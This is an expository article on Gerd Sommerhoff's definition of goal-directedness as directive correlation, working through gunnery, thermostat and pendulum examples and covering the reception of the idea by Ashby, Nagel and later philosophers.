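# Sommerhoff's directive correlation as a formal definition of goal-directedness

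## What Sommerhoff was trying to define

Directive correlation is a formal definition of goal-directed behaviour. Gerd Sommerhoff, a German-born science teacher trained in engineering, proposed it in *Analytical Biology* (Oxford University Press, 1950). Roughly, a system's behaviour is goal-directed when its response and the state of its surroundings both depend on some earlier event, and fit together so that the same outcome would have followed even if that event had been somewhat different. The definition does not refer to minds or intentions, so it can apply to a shivering animal, a growing embryo or a machine as well as to a person. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up the idea, and ashby.info's index page *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* lists entries on it in his journal from 1958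 to 1963.

### Behaviour that seems to run backwards

Before guided missiles, an anti-aircraft gunner had to aim ahead of a moving aircraft. If the aircraft flies straight at 120 metres per second and a shell takes ten seconds to reach it, a shell aimed directly at the aircraft will arrive more than a kilometre behind it. The gunner therefore aims 1,200 metres ahead, and the shell and the aircraft reach that point together. We would naturally say that the gun pointed there because the aircraft was going to be there, which explains the gun's position by something that had not happened yet.

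Taken literally, that cannot be right, because everything that moved the gun came before the shot. Light from the aircraft reached the gunner's eye, the gunner judged the aircraft's speed, and muscles turned a wheel. The aircraft's position ten seconds later could not have affected any of this. A post on the Cambridge Blog says that in purposeful behaviour generally, a future effect seems to cause the present actions that produce it, so purpose seems to violate the laws of cause and effect.

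The gunner's intention to hit the aircraft exists before the shot, and appealing to it is a fair answer for gunners, but it works less well for other things that people describe in the same language. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) gives three examples: a student walking to a lecture, a bacterium swimming towards a piece of sugar, and a torpedo that homes on the sound of a ship. The torpedo finds the ship whether it starts from the south or the west, and if a passing pod of whales draws it off course, it turns back once the noise has gone. Nobody supposes that the torpedo wants anything. Even for the gunner, appealing to an intention leaves open what physical arrangement in the gunner's head makes it an intention to hit the aircraft.

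Reliably ending up in the same place is also not enough to make a thing goal-directed. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. Most people would call the woodpecker goal-directed but not the pendulum, although the pendulum reaches its resting point from any height at which it is released. A definition in physical terms has to rest on a physical difference between the two.

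### The man and the book

Sommerhoff (1915–2002) came to biology from other fields. Born in Wiesbaden, a great-grandson of Robert and Clara Schumann, he studied engineering at the Zurich Polytechnic and then philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. During the war he was interned in Canada as an enemy alien until 1942. He then taught science at the Dragon School, a preparatory school in Oxford, where his pupils included the later Nobel laureate Tim Hunt. He presented science programmes for the BBC in the early 1960s and moved to Sevenoaks School in 1963. According to a death notice by Rhodes (2002), *Gerd Sommerhoff, OBE, teacher, inventor, researcher*, he also held a research fellowship in systems theory at University College London and wrote an autobiography, *Assume Nothing*, in which he described being persecuted as a homosexual student under the Nazis. His later books, beginning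 with *Logic of the Living Brain* (1974), were about the brain and consciousness. After his death, former pupils accused him of sexual abuse, and Sevenoaks School settled a claim by one of them.

In *Analytical Biology*, Sommerhoff wanted to explain how vast numbers of atoms that are "blind, stupid, and by inclination chaotic" can obey physical and chemical law and still make up organisms whose activities have a "purpose-like character". Sommerhoff considered this the basic problem of theoretical biology, and Ashby copied his statement of it into his journal on 26 January 1952 (ashby.info, 1952). Vitalists such as the embryologist Hans Driesch had explained the purpose-like character of life by adding a non-physical agency to the atoms, but Sommerhoff's problem required an explanation consistent with physical and chemical law. He also rejected the view that the appearance of purpose is an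 illusion that can be left undefined. He took it to be a real feature of organisms and tried to define that feature in the vocabulary of physics.

According to a Spanish review by F. Plá in *Sección Bibliográfica*, Sommerhoff begins the book with the concept of life and then analyses adaptation. He next gives directive correlation a mathematical form and applies it to many biological topics, including adaptation over evolutionary time and within one lifetime, natural selection, the coordination of an organism's activities, the fields that biologists invoked to explain how an embryo takes its shape, and memory. An appendix covers quantum theory. Each chapter starts with an analysis in words before the mathematics, which Plá thinks makes the book accessible to readers without mathematical training.

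Sommerhoff wanted to find one relation underlying adaptation, regulation, coordination and purpose, not to explain how any particular organism works. According to Lee and McShea, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had already proposed in 1943 that negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the behaviour, governs all goal-directed behaviour. But the gunner's shell gets no such correction after it leaves the barrel, and the shot is still a clear example of purposeful action. A definition based on the fit between an action and its circumstances can leave open what mechanism produces that fit.

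### The ideas the definition needs

A *variable* is anything about a system that can take one of several values, such as the temperature of a room, the angle of a gun or the speed of an aircraft. At any moment it has one actual value and a set of possible values. Suppose the aircraft in the example could have come over at any speed from 100 to 150 metres per second, and it came at 120. The other speeds are still in the set of possible values, even though they did not occur.

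A *function* is a rule that assigns to each value of one variable a single value of another. The distance the aircraft covers while the shell is in the air is a function of its speed, namely ten seconds times the speed. A competent gunner points the gun ahead of the aircraft by a distance, called the lead, that is the same function of the speed the gunner has observed. A function describes only which output goes with which input, so it doesn't require a mind, and a train of gears can turn an input into an output just as a calculation can. Plá remarks that Sommerhoff used only the qualitative side of mathematics, to express how the variables of the organism and its environment are related. A reader therefore needs the idea of dependence and hardly any numerical technique.

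Two things can also match because they have a *common cause*. A falling barometer doesn't produce the coming storm, and the storm comes too late to move the needle, but a drop in air pressure lies behind both. The gun and the aircraft are related in a similar way. When the shell leaves the barrel, the aim of the gun has not affected the aircraft's motion, and light leaving the aircraft at that moment arrives too late to change the aim. The aim and the motion match because both depend on the aircraft's speed a few seconds earlier, when the gunner observed it. The aircraft keeps that speed until the gun fires by holding its course, while the gunner's eye, brain and hand use it to set the lead. This removes the mystery from the backward-looking explanation, since the future position only seems to guide the gun because an earlier state of affairs determines that position and also guides the aim.

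Sommerhoff calls such a shared earlier variable the *coenetic variable*. Conant and Ashby later identified it with the disturbances that a regulator has to cope with. When a hunter fires at a pheasant flying past, for example, the disturbances include everything that varies in the way the bird comes. For an airport control tower, they include snow, varying demands and mechanical emergencies. Such variation is central to Sommerhoff's definition of purpose because, if the aircraft in the gunner's example always came at the same speed and height, the gun could be fixed in position and would need no gunner.

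That bolted gun shows why a common cause is not enough and the definition also needs *counterfactual variation*, meaning a change in some variable that could have happened but did not. Imagine a second gun that has jammed with its lead at 1,200 metres. An aircraft comes over at 120 metres per second, somebody pulls the trigger, and the shell hits. A working gun would have pointed the same way and hit too, so a film of the two shots would show no difference. But if the aircraft had flown at another speed, only the working gun would have adjusted its lead.

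| Speed of aircraft (m/s) | Distance flown during the shell's ten seconds (m) | Gunner's lead (m) | Jammed gun's lead (m) | Jammed gun misses by (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 |
| 120 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 140 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 200 |
| 150 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 |

If a shell destroys anything within 50 metres of its burst, the jammed gun succeeds only for speeds between 115 and 125 metres per second, while the gunner succeeds across the whole range of speeds. Calling the gunner's shot aimed and the jammed gun's shot lucky is a claim about the cases in the table that did not occur.

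Statements about what never took place are common in science, though some readers will distrust them. A chemist calls a dry lump of sugar soluble, and a mechanic can tell from a gun's gears what it would do at another setting. Such statements are true because of the thing's present construction and the laws of nature. Ashby seems to have come to much the same view around the time he was reading Sommerhoff. In *Volume 15 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1951), near several pages of extracts from Sommerhoff, the summary of a 1952 entry reads: "The concept of 'cause' implies more than one line of behaviour." If so, anyone who speaks of causes has already accepted the counterfactual variation that Sommerhoff's definition requires.

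Sommerhoff's "correlation" concerns a single occasion. To test for it, one considers each value the earlier variable could have had on that occasion, works out from the laws of the system which response and which environment would go with it, and checks whether the two match in every case. This differs from statistical correlation, which is calculated from many actual cases. A statistician might record the lead and the aircraft's speed for every firing over a year and calculate how closely the two vary together.

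Either kind of correlation can occur without the other. Suppose that every aircraft in a given week happens to fly at 120 metres per second. The gunner's lead is then 1,200 metres every time, and a constant has no statistical correlation with anything, although the gunner would have adjusted the lead to any change of speed. Now suppose that ten jammed guns are each stuck at a different lead, and that by chance each meets an aircraft flying at exactly the speed that suits it. The ten firings show a perfect correlation, though none of the guns was responding to anything. Observed correlations are therefore only evidence for the kind Sommerhoff had in mind, though often the best evidence available.

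Lee and McShea measure goal-directedness from the movements of many individuals, or from many runs of the same one, and have tried their measures on bacteria climbing a chemical gradient and on a person following a gradient of heat. One measure, persistence, is how much more likely than chance an individual is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. The other, plasticity, is how much a more distant start lengthens its path. They note that Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel had asked the simpler question of whether the system can reach the goal from a variety of starting points at all. A great advantage of Lee and McShea's measures is that one can get them by watching through a microscope. But a record of paths doesn't show whether the creature's movements match its surroundings because of a shared earlier cause. To establish that, one has to know, or find out by intervening,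 how each depends on what happened before. Lee and McShea also classify Sommerhoff's approach to goal-directedness as "behavioral", because he required flexible behaviour with respect to a target. This is fair but leaves out the causal part of his proposal, which does most to remove the puzzle about time.

### The first reviews

The book got attention quickly for a first work by an outsider. The embryologist and geneticist C. H. Waddington reviewed it for *Nature* in 1951 under the heading *The Logic of Adaptation*, which uses a respectable biological term and doesn't mention purpose. The journal *Philosophy* published a four-page review of *Analytical Biology* in October 1951. The library catalogue lists no author for that review, so the reviewer remains unidentified.

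Cambridge Core's *Crossref Citations* confirm that Ashby wrote the 1952 review of *Analytical Biology* in the *Journal of Mental Science*, a psychiatric journal. The review cites three works: a 1940 paper of his own, his *Design for a Brain*, which was then in press, and the 1943 paper on feedback. These citations suggest that he read Sommerhoff as a contributor to a problem he had been working on for more than a decade. The pages of extracts in his personal journal date from the same year, so he may well have made them while preparing the review.

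Plá called the book truly original and credited Sommerhoff with replacing biology's vague or confused ideas with precise concepts. His one reservation was that ordinary mathematics was poorly suited to these concepts, and he wanted a better method of calculation. The objection has some merit, because directive correlation concerns sets of possible values and how one set maps onto another, and the equations of classical physics are a roundabout way to express that. By 1958 Ashby was indexing his own notes on the subject under set theory.

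## The definition and its four variables

Sommerhoff's definition relates four variables at three successive times. The coenetic variable C has some value at time t0. At a later time t1 the system makes a response R, and its surroundings are in a state E, the environmental variable. R and E together settle whether an outcome G, the focal condition, occurs at t2. In *Analytical Biology*, the response is directively correlated with the environment in respect of G when four conditions hold:

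1. C could have had other values at t0, with the rest of the circumstances the same.
2. Any change of C within this set of values changes both R and E.
3. Every pair of R and E that arises from a value in the set brings about G.
4. Other pairings of those same responses and environments do not bring about G.

The set of values of C for which all this holds is the variation range.

Some later versions of the definition leave out the condition that other pairings must fail. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, credit their account of regulation to Sommerhoff, but they require only that the regulator and the rest of the system together produce a good outcome for every value of the disturbance. They list five variables instead of the four above because they count the set of all possible outcomes separately from the good outcomes within it. They also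 use different letters, with D for the coenetic variable and S for the environment.

### The conditions in symbols

Let r be the function that gives the response for each value of C, and e the function that gives the environment:

R = r(C) and E = e(C)

Let F(R, E) be a function that equals zero when a pair brings about G and differs from zero when it does not. In many cases F can simply be the distance by which the system misses its goal. The requirement that every resulting pair succeed is then

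F(r(C), e(C)) = 0 for every C in the variation range,

and the requirement that other pairings fail is

F(r(C), e(C′)) ≠ 0 whenever C and C′ are different values in the range.

So the response that suits one value of C has to fail in the environment that goes with another.

In this form, the second condition follows from the third and fourth. Suppose two values of C led to the same response, and the response succeeded both times. Then the response to one value would also succeed in the environment that goes with the other, but the definition requires such pairings to fail. The same argument works for two values that lead to the same environment. A system that meets both requirements must therefore respond differently to every value of C. Conant and Ashby's version does not have this consequence, so a regulator that never moves can count as a good one if staying still is good enough.

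The variables don't have to be numbers. Conant and Ashby point out that the scheme doesn't require linearity, continuity or a measure of distance between values. C might be the predator a monkey sees (a leopard or an eagle), and R might be the monkey's response (climbing a tree or hiding in a bush). F is then the list of combinations the monkey survives.

A variable can also combine several factors. Conant and Ashby's hunter has to cope with the angle of the bird, his own posture, the wind and the direction of the light, all of which belong to C. Anything left out of C is treated as fixed. A gunner who allows for the wind but never for the distance of the target is directed with respect to wind but not distance, so it makes little sense to ask whether the gunner's aim is directively correlated without specifying which variation is meant.

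### A gun in a crosswind

A gun firing at a fixed target in a crosswind is a simpler case than the aircraft, and small enough to work through completely. At t0 the wind C has a strength of −1, 0, 1 or 2, where positive numbers mean a wind blowing to the right. The wind stays steady until the shot lands, and each unit of wind carries the shot 3 metres sideways, so the drift is E = 3C metres. The gunner feels the wind and allows for it by aiming R = −3C metres to the side of the target, where negative numbers mean aiming to the left.

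The shot lands R + E metres to the right of the centre of the target. A hit requires R + E = 0, so F(R, E) is R + E. Four possible aims and four possible drifts make 16 pairs. The table gives the landing point for each pair, in metres to the right of the centre.

| Aim R (m) | Wind −1 (drift −3) | Wind 0 (drift 0) | Wind 1 (drift 3) | Wind 2 (drift 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **0** | 3 | 6 | 9 |
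| 0 | −3 | **0** | 3 | 6 |
| −3 | −6 | −3 | **0** | 3 |
| −6 | −9 | −6 | −3 | **0** |

Four of the 16 pairs hit, and they lie on the diagonal. The gunner produces exactly those four, because −3C + 3C = 0 for every value of C. All the conditions hold: the wind could have been different, a different wind would have changed both the drift and the aim, every resulting pair hits, and every other pair in the table misses.

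Someone who picked one of the four aims at random would hit a quarter of the time, however often each wind blows, because exactly one aim is right in each wind.

### Leaving conditions out

A gun jammed at an aim of −3 does not meet the definition because its aim is fixed, like that of the jammed anti-aircraft gun. But if the wind at this site happens to be 1 on nine days out of ten, the gun hits nine times out of ten, so its hit count would be close to the gunner's.

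The random aimer fails for another reason. The aim and the drift both vary, but a change in the wind would not have changed the aim. The random aimer has one chance in 256 of hitting with all four shots, and such a run would be luck, like the perfect record of the ten jammed guns.

An aim that depends on the wind is not enough either. A beginner who knows to correct for wind but does so in the wrong direction, aiming at R = 3C, will land shots at 6C. That is 6 metres to the left in a wind of −1, on target in still air, and 6 and 12 metres to the right in the two stronger winds. The aim and the drift both depend on the wind and are perfectly correlated in the statistical sense, but a hit requires the aim to offset the drift.

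The definition also requires the environment to vary, which excludes cases where there is nothing to adjust to. On an indoor range, for example, the drift is zero whatever the weather outside, so a gun clamped at R = 0 hits every time. It would be odd to call this an adaptation to the wind.

Finally, suppose we drop the alternative values of C and look only at what happened. The wind was 1, the aim was −3, and the shot hit. With only one value, "every pair succeeds" means only "this pair succeeded", and any event that had an effect would count as directed towards that effect. For example, a tile that slides off a roof and strikes a passer-by would count as directed towards striking the passer-by.

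### Goals that are too easy to reach

The condition that other pairings must fail matters most where success is easy. If the target extended 10 metres to each side of its centre, all 16 pairs would hit, because no shot in the table lands more than 9 metres out. The gunner would still aim at −3C, the wind would still change both the aim and the drift, and every resulting pair would still succeed. Without the last condition, the aim would count as directively correlated with the drift in respect of hitting this target, although the gunner would no longer need to adjust for the wind. So would the aim of a gunner who used the same four settings in reverse order. Any behaviour that varied with the wind would count as directed towards any outcome that was going to happen anyway, such as the sun rising the next morning.

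*Final models* (2023), a work on inferring purposes from statistical dependence, is not about Sommerhoff, but it contains a useful example. The weather is good or bad, and an agent turns the heating on or leaves it off. Bad weather without heating makes the room cold, good weather with heating makes it hot, and the other two combinations make it warm. If the agent wants a warm room, only the last two combinations succeed, so it must turn the heating on in bad weather and leave it off in good weather. If it only wants the room never to be hot, three of the four succeed, and it can leave the heating off all year whatever the weather.

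*Final models* notes that a single sunny day with the heating on would disprove the hypothesis that the agent is aiming for a warm room. A single cold day with the heating on would not confirm it, because an agent who never turns the heating off would also have it on that day. Establishing a directive correlation therefore takes more than one observation, although one can be enough to refute it.

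Taken literally, though, the condition is too strict for most real goals, because they have some tolerance. The anti-aircraft gunner's shell destroys anything within 50 metres. The right lead is 1,200 metres for an aircraft at 120 metres per second and 1,220 metres for one at 122. If the two leads are swapped, each shell misses by only 20 metres and still brings down its aircraft. Both mismatched pairs of speed and lead achieve the goal, so the standard example of aimed behaviour fails the definition.

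One solution is to consider only values of C that are far enough apart. At speeds of 100, 120 and 140 metres per second, for example, any swap of leads misses by at least 200 metres. Another is to weaken the condition and require only that no single response would have succeeded over the whole range. The example of the gun in the crosswind shows how the strict and weak versions give different results as the target grows.

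| Target extends to each side by (m) | Pairs that hit, out of 16 | Winds in which the best fixed aim hits, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 |
| 7 | 14 | 4 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 |

With 4 metres to each side, ten pairs hit, so the strict condition fails. But a gunner who wants to hit in all four winds still has to adjust for the wind, because even the best fixed aim misses in one of them. With 7 metres to each side, a gun fixed at 0 or −3 never misses. The weaker condition therefore stops holding somewhere between 4 and 7 metres, when the gunner no longer needs to adjust the aim. This seems closer to what we mean when we say a creature is responding to its circumstances to achieve something. The strict version remains useful as an ideal case, with F measuring the distance from the exact centre.

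Conant and Ashby's omission is reasonable given their purpose, because an engineer who wants an airport to run smoothly doesn't mind if part of the control system is unnecessary. But when judging whether behaviour is directed towards an outcome, it matters a good deal whether the outcome depended on that behaviour.

### When the variables change smoothly

Real winds have more than four strengths. If C varies continuously and the functions r, e and F are smooth, the matching of response and environment takes the form of an equation about rates of change. Since F(r(C), e(C)) is zero for every C in the range, it doesn't change as C changes, and so its derivative with respect to C is zero. By the chain rule,

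(∂F/∂R) · r′(C) + (∂F/∂E) · e′(C) = 0.

Here r′(C) is the rate at which the response changes with C, and ∂F/∂R is the rate at which F changes with the response while the environment stays the same. Their product is the effect of C on the outcome through the response. The other product is the effect of C on the outcome through the environment, and the two effects cancel.

For the gun in the crosswind, both partial derivatives are 1, r′ is −3 and e′ is 3, so the sum is −3 + 3 = 0. An extra unit of wind moves the shot 3 metres to the right, and the gunner's correction moves it 3 metres back.

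The effects of R and E on the outcome must be opposite, but R and E themselves can change in the same direction. When an aircraft flies one metre per second faster, it travels ten metres farther while the shell is in the air, and the gunner's lead also grows by ten metres. The miss is the lead minus the distance travelled, F = R − E, so the change in R has an effect of 10 metres on the miss and the change in E has an effect of −10.

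The response can also change by different amounts for each unit of change in C. To expose a picture correctly, a photographer needs the scene's brightness multiplied by the exposure time to equal some constant k, so F = R × E − k. The equation becomes E · r′ + R · e′ = 0, so a small percentage fall in brightness requires an equal percentage rise in exposure time. For example, if the correct exposure time is a hundredth of a second at a brightness of 100, it is a fiftieth of a second at a brightness of 50.

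One can also solve the equation for r′ and obtain the sensitivity that the response must have:

r′(C) = −(∂F/∂E) · e′(C) / (∂F/∂R)

The formula breaks down when ∂F/∂R is zero. A small change in the response then has no first-order effect on the outcome, so it cannot cancel a first-order change caused by the environment. When ∂F/∂R is not zero, the implicit function theorem guarantees that no other response close to the successful one also succeeds in the same environment. This is the smooth counterpart of the condition that other pairings must fail, but it applies only locally, so a quite different response might still work.

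The cancellation equation is weaker than the original requirement in one respect, because it guarantees only that F stays constant, possibly at the wrong value. Suppose the gun's sight has been knocked out of line, so that the gunner's aim is effectively −3C + 5. The aim still compensates fully for changes in the wind, but every shot lands 5 metres to the right of the centre. Adding the condition that at least one value of C produces a hit recovers the full requirement.

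The equation also has to hold at every point of the range. A gunner whose aim is −3C + C² satisfies it only in still air, where r′(0) is −3 and the effects of a very small change in wind cancel. The shot hits in still air, but misses by 1 metre in a wind of 1 and by 4 metres in a wind of 2. Someone who tested only the gunner's response to the slightest breeze would think the aim perfect. If C has several components, as it does for Conant and Ashby's hunter, each component has its own equation, and a hunter might satisfy the one for wind but fail the one for the angle of the bird.

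Response and environment play the same part in the equation, so a system can in principle achieve the match by changing either one. The gunner could put up a screen that halves the drift to 1.5C, and would then need to correct by only half as much. The social scientist Fred Emery relied on this breadth in *The Next Thirty Years* (1967). He takes "adaptation" to mean the responses available for dealing with whatever circumstances arise, and says that directive correlation includes adaptation but also allows for an actor who influences the environment. He wanted the wider concept for an argument about active and passive roles in planning, where planners can change the circumstances as well as adjust to them.

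Two years later Sommerhoff's chapter "The abstract characteristics of living systems" appeared in the collection *Systems thinking*, alongside papers by Ashby and Emery. The cancellation equation assumes a condition that Sommerhoff calls orthogonality, after axes that meet at right angles. The derivative ∂F/∂R describes what would happen if the aim changed and the wind did not. That makes sense only if the gun can physically point in any of its directions in any wind, so that all 16 pairs in the table are possible. Orthogonality concerns the combinations of values that R and E could have taken, while the equation describes how they actually change with C. According to the abstract of *Телеология и Живот* ("Teleology and Life"), a Bulgarian paper on Nagel, Nagel based his own model of a teleological system on this part of Sommerhoff's work.

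A definition that uses calculus also excludes cases that the original definition covers. The monkey's choice between a tree and a bush satisfies the four conditions, but it satisfies no differential equation because there is no rate of change between a leopard and an eagle. This supports Plá's complaint about the mathematics in the book.

### Why no future cause is needed

Teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes, has a bad reputation among many scientists. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, by the constructivist philosopher Ernst von Glasersfeld, quotes Nagel's explanation that people equate it with the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization". *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) also denies that goal-directedness presupposes backward causation, though it defines a goal by where a dynamical system settles rather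 than by matching.

The crosswind has the same role as the aircraft's speed in the anti-aircraft example. The gunner sets the aim by the wind at t0, the same wind is blowing when the shot leaves the gun at t1, and the landing at t2 does not affect the aim or the wind.

A sudden gust shows how this differs from a future cause. Suppose the wind is 1 when the gunner feels it and rises to 2 just before the shot, too late for the gunner to react. The aim is −3, the drift is 6, and the shot lands 3 metres to the right. If the future hit had caused the aim, the gun would have pointed at −6, which would have cancelled the drift. It pointed at −3 because the gunner aimed for the earlier wind. A gunner's aim can fit the future only to the extent that conditions at t0 already determine that future. After an unforeseeable gust, the drift no longer depends on C alone, so the aim no longer matches it.

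The future outcome appears in the definition as a standard of comparison. Whether an aim of −3C is directively correlated with the drift depends on which outcome we specify. It is correlated in respect of hitting the centre, but not in respect of hitting a post 3 metres to the right of the centre, since none of the gunner's four shots goes there. The gun and the gunner are the same in both cases. Ashby evidently noticed this dependence on a stated goal, because he indexed a journal page from 1961 under directive correlation's "need for goal". According to the summary of an entry there, people often forget that planning must have a goal (ashby.info).

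The gunner came to follow the rule −3C because it hits the target, but the hits that explain this happened before t0. A gunner learns the rule by firing in different winds, seeing where the shots land and correcting the aim. An engineer could have built the same rule into an automatic gun after similar trials. In an animal, natural selection could have produced such a rule over many generations, because ancestors whose responses fitted their surroundings left more offspring. The four conditions are compatible with any of these histories.

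## Why response and environment must be independent

A ball released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom, and it returns there after a knock. Philosophers usually look for these two features in goal-directed behaviour. If reaching one end state from many starting points were enough, the ball would be goal-directed, and so would a pendulum returning to rest. Bedau calls the problem of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

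The four conditions do not clearly exclude the ball either. Suppose a knock C at t0 sends it to the left or the right. At t1 the ball is at a distance E from the centre, and the slope of the bowl pushes it sideways with a force R. A different knock would have changed both E and R, and every such pair returns the ball to the bottom. No single fixed force would do the same, because a push that returns the ball from the right would drive it farther out on the left. So the ball meets the definition under the weaker version of the fourth condition, which requires only that no one response succeed over the whole range.

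One could accept this result. In *Teleology* (2024), Tugby asks why the ball should not count as less goal-directed than a homing missile, and points out that Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have been happy to include a weighted roulette wheel and a magnetic compass. The American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel objected that the term would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau rejects the view that an equilibrium becomes a goal when people take an interest in it, because undiscovered organisms have goals that nobody cares about, and caring whether a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl does not make the ball goal-directed.

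### Values that could have been combined differently

Sommerhoff's solution was to restrict which variables can serve as R and E. The laws of the system must allow any initial value of R to occur together with any initial value of E. If the laws allowed only matching pairs, no process would be needed to produce the match.

According to Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), the second chapter of *Analytical Biology* defines adaptation and directive correlation in counterfactual terms. The fourth condition already requires that other pairings of response and environment be possible, since otherwise we could not say that they would have failed. Later philosophers have mostly discussed the independence requirement in Nagel's version, which Bedau traces to the 1950 book. In that version, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible, within certain limits, with any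 value of the others at that moment. Sommerhoff's term "orthogonality" suggests plotting R along one axis and E along the other. The requirement is then that every point in some rectangle is a possible state. The ball does not meet it, because its force and distance can only lie on a single line.

The definition can require R and E both to be independent and to match because the two requirements apply at different times. Someone setting up the system could give R and E any values at the start, and the two match afterwards because both come to depend on C.

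To apply the test, we name R and E, choose a moment, and ask whether the system could start from that moment with any combination of their values, with its construction unchanged.

The ball's distance from the centre of the bowl and the sideways force on it are not independent. In a shallow bowl, the force on a 100-gram ball might be 0.02 newtons at 1 centimetre from the centre and 0.06 newtons at 3 centimetres. We can put the ball down wherever we like, but getting a force of 0.06 newtons at 1 centimetre would take a steeper bowl, a heavier ball or stronger gravity. The force and the distance are one variable described in two ways, as are a pendulum's displacement and the force that pulls it back.

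A thermostat meets the independence requirement. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a house that loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. C is the outside temperature, E is the rate at which the house loses heat, and R is the heater's average output. At 20 degrees indoors, the house loses 2 kilowatts when it is 10 degrees outside, 4 when it is 0 and 6 when it is −10, so the heater has to supply the same amounts to hold that temperature. The table gives the temperature at which the house would settle if the heater stayed at a given output.

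| Heater output | Outside 10° | Outside 0° | Outside −10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kW | **20°** | 10° | 0° |
| 4 kW | 30° | **20°** | 10° |
| 6 kW | 40° | 30° | **20°** |

All nine combinations are physically possible. For example, disconnecting the thermostat and leaving the heater on in mild weather produces the one in the bottom left corner. With the thermostat connected, only the three on the diagonal occur. Over several hours the heater affects the heat loss, because a warmer house loses more, but the test concerns only the values at the start.

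The same house with a broken thermostat behaves like the ball. Suppose the heater is stuck at 4 kilowatts while it is 0 degrees outside. Somebody opens a window, and the house cools to 15 degrees. When the window is shut again, the house loses only 3 kilowatts and receives 4, so it warms back up to 20. The loss fell because the house was cooler, and at a given outside temperature, the indoor temperature determines the loss. Someone who watched only the thermometer might still think the thermostat was working. Ashby was interested in how the two kinds of case are related, and the summary of a 1961 entry in his journal reads "Getting from simple equilibrium to directive correlation" (ashby.info).

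The gunner in the crosswind passes the test easily, since any of the four aims can occur in any of the four winds.

### Nagel's directively organized systems

Nagel did more than anyone else to bring the requirement into philosophy. He published an analysis of goal-directed systems in 1953, expanded it in *The Structure of Science* (1961), and returned to it in his Dewey Lectures of 1977. He wanted to show that biology does not need its own logic of explanation. Suppes (2012) writes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel favoured the approach of Sommerhoff and of Wiener's group because it applied to physical systems as well as living ones.

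*Teleology* sets out the 1961 analysis in detail. Nagel describes a system by the states of those parts that affect whether it is in some state G. When the system is in G, a change in one part is a "primary variation" if it would take the system out of G were the other parts to stay as they were. The system is "directively organized" with respect to G if, for some range of primary variations, the other parts change so that the system remains in G or returns towards it. The analysis does not specify the mechanism that produces these changes.

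Nagel's main biological example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks, the proportion of water would rise if the kidneys and muscles kept working at the same rates, but their rates change and bring it back down. When the animal sweats, the rates change the other way. In *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (1980), Suppes says that such a process must be plastic and persistent, and that the variables controlling it must be independent over their normal range.

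Nagel took the third requirement from Sommerhoff but fitted it into a different scheme. Sommerhoff's scheme has a response, an environment, and an earlier variable that affects both. Nagel's has a set of parts with equal standing, and he adds the environment as a further variable when he needs it. A disturbance in his scheme is a change in one of these variables, and the others then react to it, so he does not need a coenetic variable. His scheme suits the blood and the thermostat, which hold something steady, better than it suits the anti-aircraft gunner, who was not keeping anything in state G before hitting the aircraft.

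Nagel also made G part of what identifies a system, whereas Sommerhoff's definition can be applied to any outcome we specify. And he had another reason for requiring independence. Bedau notes that in 1961 Nagel introduced the requirement partly as a routine precaution against redundant descriptions, since listing a variable separately adds nothing if we can calculate it from the others. A few pages later, Nagel used the same requirement to exclude the pendulum from the class of goal-directed systems.

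### Which variables have to be independent?

Because Nagel's parts have equal standing, it isn't obvious which of them must be independent of which. Bedau works through several readings and finds a counterexample to each. If a system needs only two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because its length varies with the temperature and its weight depends on gravity. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath qualifies, but neither the rubber band nor the magnet makes a pendulum any more goal-directed.

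These examples are weaker objections to Sommerhoff's version, because he requires independence between the same two variables that have to match. The temperature of the rubber band and the strength of gravity are independent, but they do not have to match for the bob to come to rest. Nor do the pull of the magnet and the pull of gravity, since the bob would come to rest at the bottom under gravity alone. In both pendulums, the displacement and the total restoring force do have to match, but at any given temperature and strength of gravity and magnet, the displacement determines the force, so they are not independent.

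In *Teleology* (1976), the philosopher Andrew Woodfield objected that requiring the disturbing influences to be independent of the restoring ones would exclude the systems the requirement was supposed to pick out. In a goal-directed system that is working properly, the restoring influence varies to balance the disturbance, so the two are not independent.

Nagel replied in 1977 with the example of the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. Nagel pointed out that if the governor is not connected to the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The laws of nature alone do not link the two, so the balance between them must come from how the machine is built.

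Bedau answers that this is just as true of the ball. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, the ball's position no longer determines a force that returns it to the centre, because that relation came from the way the bowl was built. So if taking a system apart is a fair test of independence, the ball's position and the restoring force are independent too.

We can show this independence without taking the governor apart, however. The weighted arms take time to swing out, so the engine's current speed does not determine their spread at that instant. Someone could hold the arms of a connected governor wide apart while the engine turns slowly, and then let go. The force on a ball in an unbroken bowl can't be set separately in this way, because the ball's distance from the bottom always determines it. So if we test for independence using the initial values of an intact system, the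 governor passes but the ball does not.

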